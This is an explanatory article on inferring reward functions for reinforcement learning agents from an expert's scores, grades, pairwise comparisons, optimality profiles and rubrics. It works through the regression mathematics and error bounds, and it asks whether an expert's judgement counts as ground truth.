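# Learning reward from an expert's judgement of behaviour, and whether that judgement is ground truth

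## What does it mean to learn a reward from an expert's judgement?

An artificial agent, such as a robot arm or a program that books appointments, needs a goal in a form it can compute with. One way to supply the goal is to show an expert recordings of behaviour, ask her how good each one is, and use her answers to infer a numerical rule for the agent to pursue. The expert acts as a judge and need not be able to perform the task herself. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal of success. Most reinforcement learning takes that signal as given, whereas this method derives it from the expert's opinion of the behaviour she has watched.

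### Agents, rewards and returns

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) introduces the field with the example of a self-driving car merging onto a busy freeway. The car is the agent. At each moment it is in some state (its speed, its place on the ramp, the gaps in the traffic) and takes an action, such as braking or accelerating. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. A trajectory is one attempt at the merge, recorded as a sequence of states and actions.

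A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. For the merge, Arora and Doshi suggest +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring traffic near the merging point, and −1 for an action that does the opposite. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

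With γ = 0.9, an attempt that earns +1, +1 and then −1 has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return.

However, the agent will pursue only what the reward function contains. Under the rule above, a car that matches the traffic's speed exactly and slides in a metre from the next bumper gets the maximum reward. The designer can add a term for the gap, but then she has to decide how much speed each extra metre is worth, and a term for comfort will raise the same question. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses driving as its example because it is hard to write down exactly how the different aims trade off, even though drivers make the trade all the time.

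### Inferring the reward from what an expert does

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out a way round the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from good behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for the behaviour. Researchers usually simplify the task by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of behaviour such as speed or distance to the next car, so they only have to find the weights. In an early success that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

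Learning a reward function is preferable to copying the expert's actions mainly because a reward function transfers better to new conditions. A policy learned on a dry road may be useless on ice, where the same braking has different effects. The preference for a safe gap still holds there, and the agent can work out a new way to satisfy it.

The inference is also underdetermined because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. One of them gives zero reward everywhere, so every trajectory has a return of zero and no policy beats the expert's. Watching the expert in a second environment that responds differently to her actions can resolve much of the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which environments to choose, because each demonstration takes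 substantial effort to collect.

Choosing the reward that makes the expert's behaviour look best assumes that the expert is good at the task. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still lists the expert's imperfection among the field's central concerns. For some tasks, good demonstrations hardly exist. A person who can throw a basketball may not know how to make a robot arm throw one, and would first have to learn to operate the arm well.

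### From demonstrator to judge

Instead of demonstrating a task, an expert can judge how others perform it. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) describes this as changing the expert's role from demonstrator to judge, and compares her to an Olympic judge or a food critic. She scores each trajectory, and a regression finds the reward function whose returns come closest to her scores. The trajectories can come from the learner itself, a third party or an old log file. Some of them should be bad, because a learner that saw only excellent merges would learn little about how much worse a near miss is than a slow approach.

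Scores also provide information that demonstrations lack. The all-zero reward function fits any demonstration, but it predicts the same return for every trajectory, so a judge who gives one merge a 3 and another an 8 rules it out.

The benefit of scoring behaviour depends on how good that behaviour is. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches on small, randomly generated problems, degrading the behaviour in steps from optimal to random. With 500 trajectories, one standard inverse method needed behaviour that was optimal in about 80% of states to match the score-based method, and a second needed about 55%. Scoring may therefore be wasted effort if nearly all the recorded behaviour is expert.

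A reward can be learned from mostly poor behaviour, but the collection has to include some successful behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020) learned a reward for a simulated moon landing from the runs of 100 policies of low to middling quality. The agent they trained on it ended up hovering above the landing site without ever landing. Adding three trajectories from a near-optimal policy fixed this.

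Learning from scores still requires a competent expert. Burchfiel and colleagues note that the traditional approach assumes a near-optimal demonstrator, while theirs assumes a near-optimal scorer. They also note that traditional methods look for some reward function that would produce the expert's behaviour, whereas learning from scores aims to recover the expert's actual reward function, the one she has in her head. This assumes that she has one and that her scores reflect it.

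### Where people turn to judges

Judging a robot's grasp takes more than checking whether the object leaves the table. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues trained a robot hand to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars, using only the forces at its fingertips and no camera. A hand-written reward for reaching a certain total force taught the robot to lift the box, but at the wrong angle, and "keep it level" was hard to express in terms of fingertip force. A person rating grasps between −1000 and +1000 could mark the tilted ones down. The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each, requesting only 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The requests rose sharply in the third trial when a thumb joint failed. Three trials are not many, and the researchers had no correct reward function to test the result against, so they had to sort the grasps into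 failed, mediocre and good themselves.

Robotics still has this problem. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards for real robots typically came from laborious human labelling or brittle hand-written formulas, and that none of the 22 vision-language models it tested (models that take in both images and text) did well across all tasks. Automatic judges have since improved. *RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra told success from failure with 93.3% balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rates on successes and on failures, over 268 runs of one type of robot. Chen also had a person label 200 clips posted by other robot owners, and in 65 of them the person could not say whether the robot had succeeded. Chen reasonably left those 65 out of the accuracy figures, so the figures for that set cover only clips on which the person gave a definite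 answer.

The recorded outcome of an operation is an incomplete measure of the surgeon's skill, since a patient may recover well after a clumsy operation or badly after a good one. Haug and colleagues use the surgeon as their example of someone whose performance a list of good and bad outcomes cannot capture, because part of the skill lies in subtle qualities of movement. Hospitals and researchers therefore ask other surgeons to watch and rate operations. In *Error-based assessment of technical performance in pediatric laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, two surgeons who had each performed over 100 such operations rated anonymised videos on seven aspects of technique, including respect for tissue, instrument handling and the flow of the operation, with up to five points for each. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* argues for automation,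 citing how slow such review is. A reward function that reproduced the ratings could assess trainees at any hour, whether or not anyone ever built a robot to maximise it.

In spoken dialogue systems, which talk with people to get something done, the person best placed to judge is the user. El Asri and colleagues worked from 1,734 real conversations in which users tried to find the one appointment slot free in both their own calendar and the system's, then rated the experience from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a model to predict these ratings from features such as the number of turns and the number of speech recognition failures, used it to score simulated conversations, and learned a reward from the scores. The resulting policy needed 4.8 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for a hand-written one, but did worse on task completion, a measure of how well the agreed slot suited both sides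 (0.79 against 0.88). Its predicted user rating was slightly higher, at 8.45 against 8.27. No live user rated the new policy, so this is weaker evidence of user satisfaction than real ratings would be.

### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

In each of these cases the learner treats the scores as roughly right, but they can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose for now that a trajectory has a correct score, v, and that the judge gives it a score s. Noise is error that varies from case to case and averages to zero. For example, the judge may be tired, or she may score a trajectory generously because the one before it was very bad. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which averaging doesn't remove, as when she always marks down an unfamiliar technique.

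A standard identity separates the two. Write the error s − v as (s − E[s]) + (E[s] − v), where E[s] is the judge's average score for that trajectory over many occasions. Square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because s − E[s] averages to zero, which leaves

E[(s − v)²] = (E[s] − v)² + E[(s − E[s])²]

or, in words, mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance. Take a trajectory whose correct score is 6:

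- Judge A gives it 4 half the time and 8 half the time: bias 0, variance 4, mean squared error 0² + 4 = 4.
- Judge B gives it 8 every time: bias 2, variance 0, mean squared error 2² + 0 = 4.

The two judges are equally inaccurate on a single score, but collecting more scores reduces only A's error. If we ask each of them four times and average the answers, A's mean squared error drops from 4 to 1 (if her errors are independent), while B's stays at 4.

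Reliability is how consistent judgements are across occasions or judges, and validity is how closely they track what they are supposed to measure. Judge B is perfectly reliable and would look like the better judge to anyone who did not know the correct score. We can measure reliability from the scores alone, by asking the same judge again or asking another one, but to measure validity we need v, or a later, independently recorded outcome to stand in for it. Evidence of reliability is easily used as if it were evidence of validity. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, in which surgeons scored one another's kidney operations from video, acknowledges that a reviewer's subjective opinion may have affected the scores, then offers the reassurance that no reviewer was a significant outlier. That checks only reliability, because an opinion shared by all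 the reviewers could have affected the scores without making any of them an outlier.

The literature on reward learning uses "noise" more loosely. Burchfiel and colleagues use it to cover inconsistency, judging bias and the rounding forced by a five-star scale, although the random error they added to scores in their experiments was symmetric around zero and so contained no bias. El Asri and colleagues explicitly assume that the noise averages to zero, which makes every judge a version of Judge A.

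### What "ground truth" refers to

All these definitions depend on v, the correct score. Machine learning researchers usually call such a score ground truth, meaning the label that counts as correct when someone trains or tests a model. Haug and colleagues base their method on a summary of how much time the recorded behaviour spends in states of high or low reward. They describe this summary as a distribution over "ground truth" rewards, and add that it "may for example reflect the subjective opinion of an expert" who judges the behaviour.

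This tension doesn't appear in their experiments because they didn't ask an expert. They computed the distribution from the reward function already programmed into the moon-landing simulator, which is plainly ground truth. No such function exists for the surgeon in their introduction. Burchfiel and colleagues also tested with a synthetic expert. They labelled the 1,350 squares of a satellite image by hand, assigning 10 to road, 1 to grass and −10 to trees, and derived the expert's scores from those labels. They call the labels ground truth too, although they chose the numbers themselves.

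When a human judge replaces the simulator, her label could be an estimate, accurate or not, of an independent fact about how good the behaviour was. It could record whether the behaviour meets her own standard, if meeting that standard is what makes behaviour good for the purposes of the task. Or it could be one opinion among several, which another equally qualified judge might not share.

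## How is a reward function computed from an expert's scores?

Score regression treats each score as an equation whose unknowns are the rewards of the states the trajectory passed through. El Asri and colleagues call this score-based inverse reinforcement learning and Burchfiel and colleagues call it distance minimisation, but both are ordinary linear regression.

### From scores to weights

Suppose that a state s has features φ(s), a list of k numbers, and that its reward is their weighted sum, w·φ(s). Discounting the rewards and adding them up along a trajectory τ gives

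return = w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … = w·ψ(τ)

where ψ(τ) = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … is the list of discounted feature sums. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a robot's grip is stable (1) in the first and third states but not in the second (0), its sum for grip stability is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The learner can compute ψ(τ) from the recording alone, without a model of how the robot's actions change its state. Only the weights are unknown. They are the same for a single state as for a whole run, so a score for the run carries information about the states.

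The method models the judge's score as the return plus an error:

score = w·ψ(τ) + η

Least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the predicted returns. If M is a table with one row of feature sums per trajectory and v is the column of scores, the solution is ŵ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀv.

Take a judge who cares about two features of a grasp, grip stability and smooth appearance, and weights them 4 and 1. Three grasps have feature sums (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If she scores them exactly, she gives 4, 1 and 5, and the regression returns (4, 1). Now suppose she errs a little and gives 4.3, 0.8 and 4.7. No pair of weights fits all three scores, because 4.3 + 0.8 is 5.1. The squared error is smallest where

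2w₁ + w₂ = 4.3 + 4.7 = 9.0
w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8 + 4.7 = 5.5

which gives w₁ ≈ 4.17 and w₂ ≈ 0.67. The sum of the weights is nearly right (4.83 instead of 5), but the balance between them is further off: stability now counts 6.25 times as much as appearance, when it should count four times as much. These three grasps are better at fixing the sum than the balance, because one of them shows both features together.

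The fitted weights predict scores of 4.17, 0.67 and 4.83. Each differs by 0.13 from the score the judge gave, although her actual errors were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences are smaller than her errors because the regression adjusted the weights to fit part of those errors. The regression would fit all of an error that followed the features exactly, such as a constant bonus for smooth appearance, leaving no difference.

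### Why the score can't serve as the final reward

El Asri and colleagues argue against skipping the regression and giving the agent the score as a reward in the last state, because two trajectories can end in the same state with similar scores but very different lengths. Suppose a judge gives 8 to a trajectory of ten steps and 8 to one of fifty. With γ = 0.9, a final reward of 8 is worth 8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 at the start of the short trajectory and 8 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.04 at the start of the long one, so the agent would value them very differently even though the judge scored them equally. And if two trajectories end in the same state with different scores, that state would need two different rewards.

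An agent can also learn from total scores without a reward function, by making the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. This requires a score for every new run, whereas a fitted reward function can evaluate runs that the judge never sees. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that this method fails when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, because the number of runs needed can then grow exponentially with the length of a run. They therefore put the same regression inside the learning loop, using the number of visits to each state and action as features. The agent refits the rewards after each run and chooses its next policy partly to explore where the estimates are uncertain. Its total shortfall against the best policy then grows only with the square root of the number of runs, so the average shortfall per run shrinks towards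 zero.

### How many trajectories the regression needs

Each score supplies one equation, so finding k unknown weights requires at least k trajectories, and their feature sums must be linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. If the judge had scored only the grasp with sums (1, 1), her score of 5 would fit the weights (4, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 0) equally well. Even a careful score for another grasp with sums (2, 2) wouldn't help, because those sums are twice the first grasp's. An agent given the weights (1, 4) would sacrifice grip for smoothness.

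When there are more features than scores, Burchfiel and colleagues use LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes most of them to zero. This assumes that only a few features matter. It still doesn't determine the weights in the grasp example, since (4, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 0) all incur the same penalty.

The learner could instead try to produce the trajectories it lacks, but this would require finding a policy with a specified set of average feature sums. Burchfiel and colleagues proved that this problem is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

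### What the guarantees require of the judge

Burchfiel and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by pursuing the fitted reward in place of the true one. Let δ be the largest error in any of the judge's scores, and ε the largest gap between a score and the fitted prediction. For every scored trajectory, the predicted return is then within δ + ε of the true return. Because returns are linear in the feature sums, the same is true of any weighted average of scored trajectories. Now compare the policy that is truly best with the one that looks best under the fitted reward, and suppose that the average feature sums of both lie within the range of such weighted averages (the convex hull of the scored behaviour). Then

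true value of the best policy
≤ its predicted value + (δ + ε)
≤ predicted value of the chosen policy + (δ + ε)
≤ true value of the chosen policy + 2(δ + ε)

so the loss is at most 2(δ + ε). In the noisy grasp example, δ = 0.3 and ε ≈ 0.13, which guarantees a loss of no more than 0.87. The actual loss is zero if the agent must choose among the three grasps, because both the true and the fitted weights put (1, 1) on top.

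This guarantee holds for any kind of error, including bias, as long as no single error exceeds δ. But δ is the only quantity in the bound that the learner can't calculate from the data. Collecting more scores doesn't reduce it, because adding scores can only leave the largest error the same or increase it.

The condition on the range also means that the guarantee holds only if at least one scored trajectory was already as good as the best policy is on average, because a weighted average can't exceed its best member. Outside the range, the possible error grows. A run with sums (3, 3) has three times the sums of the third grasp, and the bound on its prediction error is also three times as large. The moon lander that Haug and colleagues trained on mediocre runs hovered and never landed. It learned by a different method, but its data had the same gap.

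El Asri and colleagues offer a guarantee that does improve with more scores, but it asks more of the judge. Her errors must average to zero and very large ones must be rare. The expected squared error of the predicted returns, over and above the noise in the scores themselves, is then roughly

σ² × d / n

for d features, n trajectories and noise with standard deviation σ. With 100 features, 1,000 trajectories and a standard deviation of one point, that is 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 points. Halving the typical error takes four times as many trajectories. If the judge leans in a consistent direction, the estimate still settles down as scores accumulate, but it can settle on the wrong weights.

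Getting from accurate returns to a good policy adds further factors to the bound. One becomes large when some features nearly always occur together, because their separate weights are then hard to infer from the scores. Another is 2/(1 − γ)², which is 200 when γ = 0.9. A third depends on how much the relevant policies' behaviour differs from the behaviour in the data, and El Asri and colleagues concede that it can hardly be estimated. The theorem shows how fast errors shrink, but nobody could use it to certify a particular robot.

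### When the judge doesn't add

Both guarantees also assume that the judge's correct score is a sum of rewards over the run. Burchfiel and colleagues state this assumption and defend it on the grounds that reinforcement learning makes a corresponding one. People who mark out of ten may not score this way. A judge could easily give 8 to both a careful ten-second grasp and an equally careful twenty-second one, although a sum of positive rewards would be larger for the longer grasp.

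Even a judge who does add up rewards provides much less information than one who marks every step. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) studied a learner with a fixed set of recorded runs, each with H steps and one score that is correct on average. They found that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as H⁴, and proved that no algorithm can do better. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is H³, which is smaller by a factor of H, or 50 for a task of 50 steps.

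Learning is far harder if the score is 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie constructed problems of this kind in which any learner needs on the order of 2ᴴ runs for H steps, or about a million for 20 steps. Almost every run contains a failed step and scores 0, which doesn't show which step failed. An examiner who fails a whole operation for a single slip scores in roughly this way. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a problem that is easy for agents that gather their own data when they get feedback at every step, but not when they get one score per run.

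### Tests with simulated judges

Testing the method requires knowing the true reward, so researchers have mostly simulated the judge. El Asri and colleagues generated 50 random decision problems with 100 states each and gave every state its own weight. They scored random runs, averaging about 100 steps, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the true return and rounding to a whole number. Returns could range from 0 to 10, but the true returns of random runs clustered around 5, so an error of one point was large compared with the differences between them. The learned policy's shortfall still approached zero as the number of scored runs rose from 100 to 1,000. With 500 runs, results became worse and more erratic as they raised the noise in steps to a standard deviation of 5.

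The comparison with learning from demonstrations, described earlier for 500 runs, also depended on the number of scores. With 300 runs, the two standard methods matched score regression once the behaviour was optimal in about 60% and 40% of states, thresholds about 15 to 20 percentage points lower than with 500 runs.

Burchfiel and colleagues tested navigation across their satellite image, using five features for the probabilities that a square was road, grass, dirt, shrub or tree. They measured the learned policy's value as a fraction of the best policy's value. With 30 random trajectories and a judge restricted to five evenly spaced scores, this fraction averaged above 0.8. They also tested heavy noise by multiplying each score by a random factor between 0 and 2, and the fraction still reached almost 0.8 after nine trajectories.

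These fractions somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers first shifted all the rewards up so that the lowest was zero, to avoid negative values. This made a grass square worth 11 and a road square 20, so an agent that started on grass and never left it would get at least 0.55. The results do show that the method can estimate five weights despite a lot of noise, provided the noise is symmetric.

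A harder version replaced the five terrain features with about 63,000 generic measurements of colour and texture. LASSO reached more than 0.88 after 30 exactly scored trajectories, even though 30 equations cannot determine 63,000 weights. Presumably many of the measurements distinguish road from trees, so the agent can steer well even when the weights are on the wrong ones. Performance held up when noise changed the scores by up to an eighth, but fell noticeably with more noise. Burchfiel and colleagues also trained on one half of the image and tested on the other. The scored runs came from three vehicles that handled differently, including one that got permanently stuck whenever it entered trees. The reward transferred well to a fourth vehicle with reliable steering, as it should, because the method never has to model how the recorded vehicles move.

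The dialogue system came closer to using a human judge, although its scores came from a model fitted to users' ratings. As the number of training dialogues rose from 500 to 1,500, the average conversation under the learned policy became 0.8 turns shorter and the predicted rating rose by 0.07, but task completion hardly changed and stayed below the hand-written policy's. Accepting worse appointments in exchange for shorter conversations is a success if the rating model weighs the two correctly, which the regression cannot check.

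Later work has replaced hand-picked features with neural networks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, argue that the 2016 methods cannot handle suboptimal behaviour or complex, high-dimensional tasks. The criticism about complexity is fair, but those methods were built to handle suboptimal behaviour. Their own network learns which of two runs scored higher, rather than learning to match the scores, and is trained to be more confident when the gap is wide. Under their settings, a half-point lead counts as a 92% chance that the run is better and an eight-point lead as 99.5%. In a small test with human scorers, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) still uses direct regression on scores, adding it to a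 method that sorts runs into rating classes, while *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses only the order of the classes.

### Choosing which behaviour to score

Score regression starts with a set of trajectories that have already been scored. Daniel and colleagues developed active reward learning for a robot that is still practising, when the expert's time is scarce and most early attempts are not worth rating. Their method improves the robot's policy and reward model together, and requests a rating only when it is likely to be useful.

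Daniel and colleagues' reward model is a Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts the rating of a new attempt from the ratings of similar ones and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The similarity of two attempts is 1 when their features (which the paper calls outcomes) are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The reward no longer has to be linear in the features. It also applies to the whole attempt, which works here because the robot chooses one set of control parameters per attempt and doesn't need to divide the credit among states. Like El Asri and colleagues' regression, the model assumes that the expert's errors average to zero.

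After each batch of attempts, the algorithm looks for the most promising one, for example the attempt most likely to beat the best so far. If the expert has already rated it, the algorithm stops asking until the next batch. Otherwise it requests a rating only if

σ / √β > λ

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the attempt, √β is the estimated standard deviation of the expert's noise, and λ is a threshold set by the designer. When a rating is worth requesting, the robot repeats the attempt for the expert to watch, updates the model and searches again. It considers only attempts it has already made, because it doesn't know how to produce a chosen set of features on demand.

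A small calculation shows the rule at work. Suppose that the expert has rated one grasp, at 600, that her noise has a standard deviation of 100, and that before any ratings the model expects 0 with an uncertainty of 500. With λ = 3, it would treat new grasps as follows:

| Similarity to the rated grasp | Predicted rating | Uncertainty σ | σ / √β | Request a rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 577 | 98 | 0.98 | No |
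| 0.9 | 519 | 235 | 2.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 288 | 436 | 4.4 | Yes, if most promising |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 5.0 | Yes, if most promising |

A higher threshold λ saves the expert's time but reduces accuracy. On a simulated arm learning to reach a target, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings and moderately reduced performance, and the results had clearly begun to worsen by λ = 2. Daniel and colleagues nevertheless set λ to 3 for the real robot hand, which made ten batches of 15 attempts in each trial.

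The rule explains the jump to 27 ratings in the third grasping trial. With a broken thumb joint, the hand could no longer reproduce its successful grasps and began trying others. These produced fingertip forces unlike any the expert had rated, so the uncertainty rose above the threshold and the robot started requesting ratings again. In another trial, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings from the first trial. This presumably worked because a firm, level grip produces similar forces on both objects.

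The researchers had no correct reward function to test against, so they graded each grasp −1 if the hand failed to lift the object or dropped it when nudged, 0 if the grip was stable but the object tilted, and 1 if it was stable and level. They used these grades only for evaluation. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues say in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, a longer account of the work, that they were the human experts. The people who rated the grasps during training therefore also decided what counted as a good grasp in the test. Anyone watching could confirm that an object had fallen or tilted, but the researchers chose to score a tilted object exactly halfway between a dropped one and a level one.

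The longer account also gives a better rule for choosing which attempts the expert should rate. The new rule skips ratings that would make the reward model more accurate without changing what the robot does next. For each candidate attempt, the algorithm considers the ratings it might receive, calculates how far each would shift the next policy, and asks for a rating only if the expected shift is large enough. In a simulation of swinging a pendulum upright, this took fewer than half as many ratings as choosing the attempt most likely to be an improvement. A real robot learned the swing in all three trials, with about eight ratings on average. The designers would have struggled to name a target value for one of the features, the pendulum's energy, but it could be learned from the ratings.

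Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, apply a similar approach to robots that physically assist people. Their algorithm also learns to predict how a new control setting will affect the user, so it can design an informative trial, whereas Daniel and colleagues' robot had to pick from past attempts. The user compares two settings instead of scoring them. They tested the algorithm on 30 simulated users, with preferences drawn from the same family of smooth functions that it fits. Real users' preferences may not belong to that family.

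## What exactly does an expert report when judging behaviour?

Score regression treats a judge's score of 8 as the return plus some error. Few people could say what separates their 8 from their 7, so researchers often ask for something easier: a grade, a choice between two recordings, a rough description of how much of the behaviour was good, or a checklist. To turn any of these answers into a reward function, the learner has to assume how the answer depends on the reward. If that assumption is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward function even if the judge made no mistakes.

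### Grades

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed people one clip at a time (a short stretch of a trajectory) and asked for a grade, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their learner predicts each clip's return, rescales the predictions so that the worst clip gets 0 and the best gets 1, and divides that range into one interval per grade. If R is a clip's rescaled return and grade i covers the interval from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, then

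P(grade i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

where a larger k means a more consistent judge. The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies inside the interval, so the grade whose interval contains R is the most probable. With three equal intervals and k = 10, a clip at R = 0.5 has a 60% chance of "neutral" and a 20% chance of each of the others. At R = 0.65, just short of the boundary, "neutral" leads "good" by only 50% to 44%.

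The learner places the boundaries so that each interval holds as many clips as the judge put in that grade. This copes with a lenient judge, whose interval for "good" will simply hold most of the clips. However, the formula gives "good" its highest probability at the middle of the interval, so training pulls the predicted returns of all the good clips towards the same number. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proves that this can rule out the judge's actual reward function. The method proposed there uses only the order of the grades. It draws one trajectory from each grade, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the gap between rank and grade:

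loss = (1/n) Σ (rank − grade)²

If three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. If the judge makes no mistakes, meaning that every trajectory with a higher grade has a higher return than every trajectory with a lower grade, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that agree with her grades. In a study with human raters on two simulated robot tasks, the ranking method did better than White and colleagues' method, although the participants differed considerably.

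Finer grades don't always help. In White and colleagues' tests with a simulated judge, a scale with more grades improved the results for a two-legged walker but worsened them for a four-legged robot.

### Comparisons

A judge who compares two clips only has to pick the better one. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes her choice depend on the difference between the two returns:

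P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The judge has a 73% chance of choosing A when A leads by 1, and a 95% chance when A leads by 3. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the judge's recorded choices most probable.

Under this model, the learner can use the judge's inconsistency to infer how much better one option is than another. If she picks A nine times out of ten, A's lead must be about ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If she picks A every time, the learner knows only that A is better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that even an unlimited number of such noise-free comparisons may not be enough to identify a reward function whose best policies are the right ones.

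Comparisons also leave out how good the behaviour is in absolute terms. Adding 100 to the return of every clip changes none of the probabilities, so the learner may learn that one grasp is better than another but not that both would crush the box. White and colleagues raise this objection. Their participants also found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

### Profiles

An expert could describe a whole collection of behaviour instead of judging clips one by one, for example by saying that nothing useful happened half the time, a quarter was acceptable and a quarter was good. Haug and colleagues call this description an optimality profile. They fit a reward function so that the rewards of the recorded states have nearly the same distribution as the profile.

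They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting work as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For two lists of n equally likely rewards, this means sorting both lists and averaging the gaps:

W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

If the profile is 0, 0, 1, 2 and the current reward function produces 0, 1, 1, 2, the distance is 1/4. (Haug and colleagues typically used a version that squares the gaps.)

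Many different assignments of reward can match the same profile perfectly. Suppose the recordings contain four states, each equally often, and the profile is 0, 0, 1, 2. There are 12 ways to assign those rewards to the states, and all match the profile exactly. The 2 may go to a safe landing in one assignment and to a crash in another. In general, the learner can swap the rewards of any two states that occur equally often without changing the distribution, and with continuous states there are infinitely many such swaps.

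The learner therefore needs information about particular trajectories. Haug and colleagues typically supplied 10 to 50 pairs of trajectories, each pair ranked by return, and the actual returns of fewer than ten other trajectories. They fed the pairs into the Bradley–Terry formula. But without the profile, the same pairs and known returns gave a clearly worse reward function.

The learner also needs to know how far ahead the judge was looking. In a large grid with one good exit and one bad exit, an excellent policy and a terrible one both spend almost all their time on neutral squares, so their profiles of immediate reward look alike. To tell them apart, the judge has to describe how promising each moment was for future reward.

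### Rubrics

An expert who writes a rubric does her judging before the behaviour exists. She lists criteria and gives each a weight, and someone else, nowadays often a language model, checks which criteria a response meets. *RAR²* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score = Σ w·c / Σ max(w, 0)

where w is a criterion's weight and c, between 0 and 1, is how far the response meets it. Faults have negative weights.

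Scoring with a rubric assumes that merits and faults can be added together, using weights the expert can set in advance. For example, a rubric for grasping might give 5 for lifting the box, 3 for keeping it level and −4 for crushing the cardboard. A level grasp that lifts the box but crushes it then scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5, where 8 is the highest possible total. If the expert thinks a crushed box is a complete failure, this score doesn't match her view, and she may not notice the problem until she sees such a grasp.

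Rubrics have become a common way to bring expert judgement into language model training. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations released in 2025, and PRBench contains 1,100 expert-written tasks in finance and law. For *RAR²*, Tencent's Hunyuan Team and university colleagues had a language model check the same responses against the same criteria several times. On HealthBench, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. Their method drops a criterion when the differences it shows between responses could easily come from the checker's inconsistency. A small model trained this way scored 49.7% on HealthBench, compared with 46.2% under Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method that keeps every criterion. A larger model scored 74.3%, compared with 69.7%. These scores also come from rubric verdicts, so they measure how well the models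 learned to satisfy the rubrics, and a physician might judge the answers differently.

A change that makes the checker more reliable can also make it less valid. When the researchers made it always give its most probable verdict, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

### A general form

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat an answer as a choice from a set of options, each standing for some behaviour of the robot, and assume that the probability of choosing an option is exponential in its reward:

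P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all the options c′. ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, r is the reward of the whole trajectory, and β measures how consistent the judge is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option. After each choice, the robot shifts its belief towards reward functions that make the choice likely.

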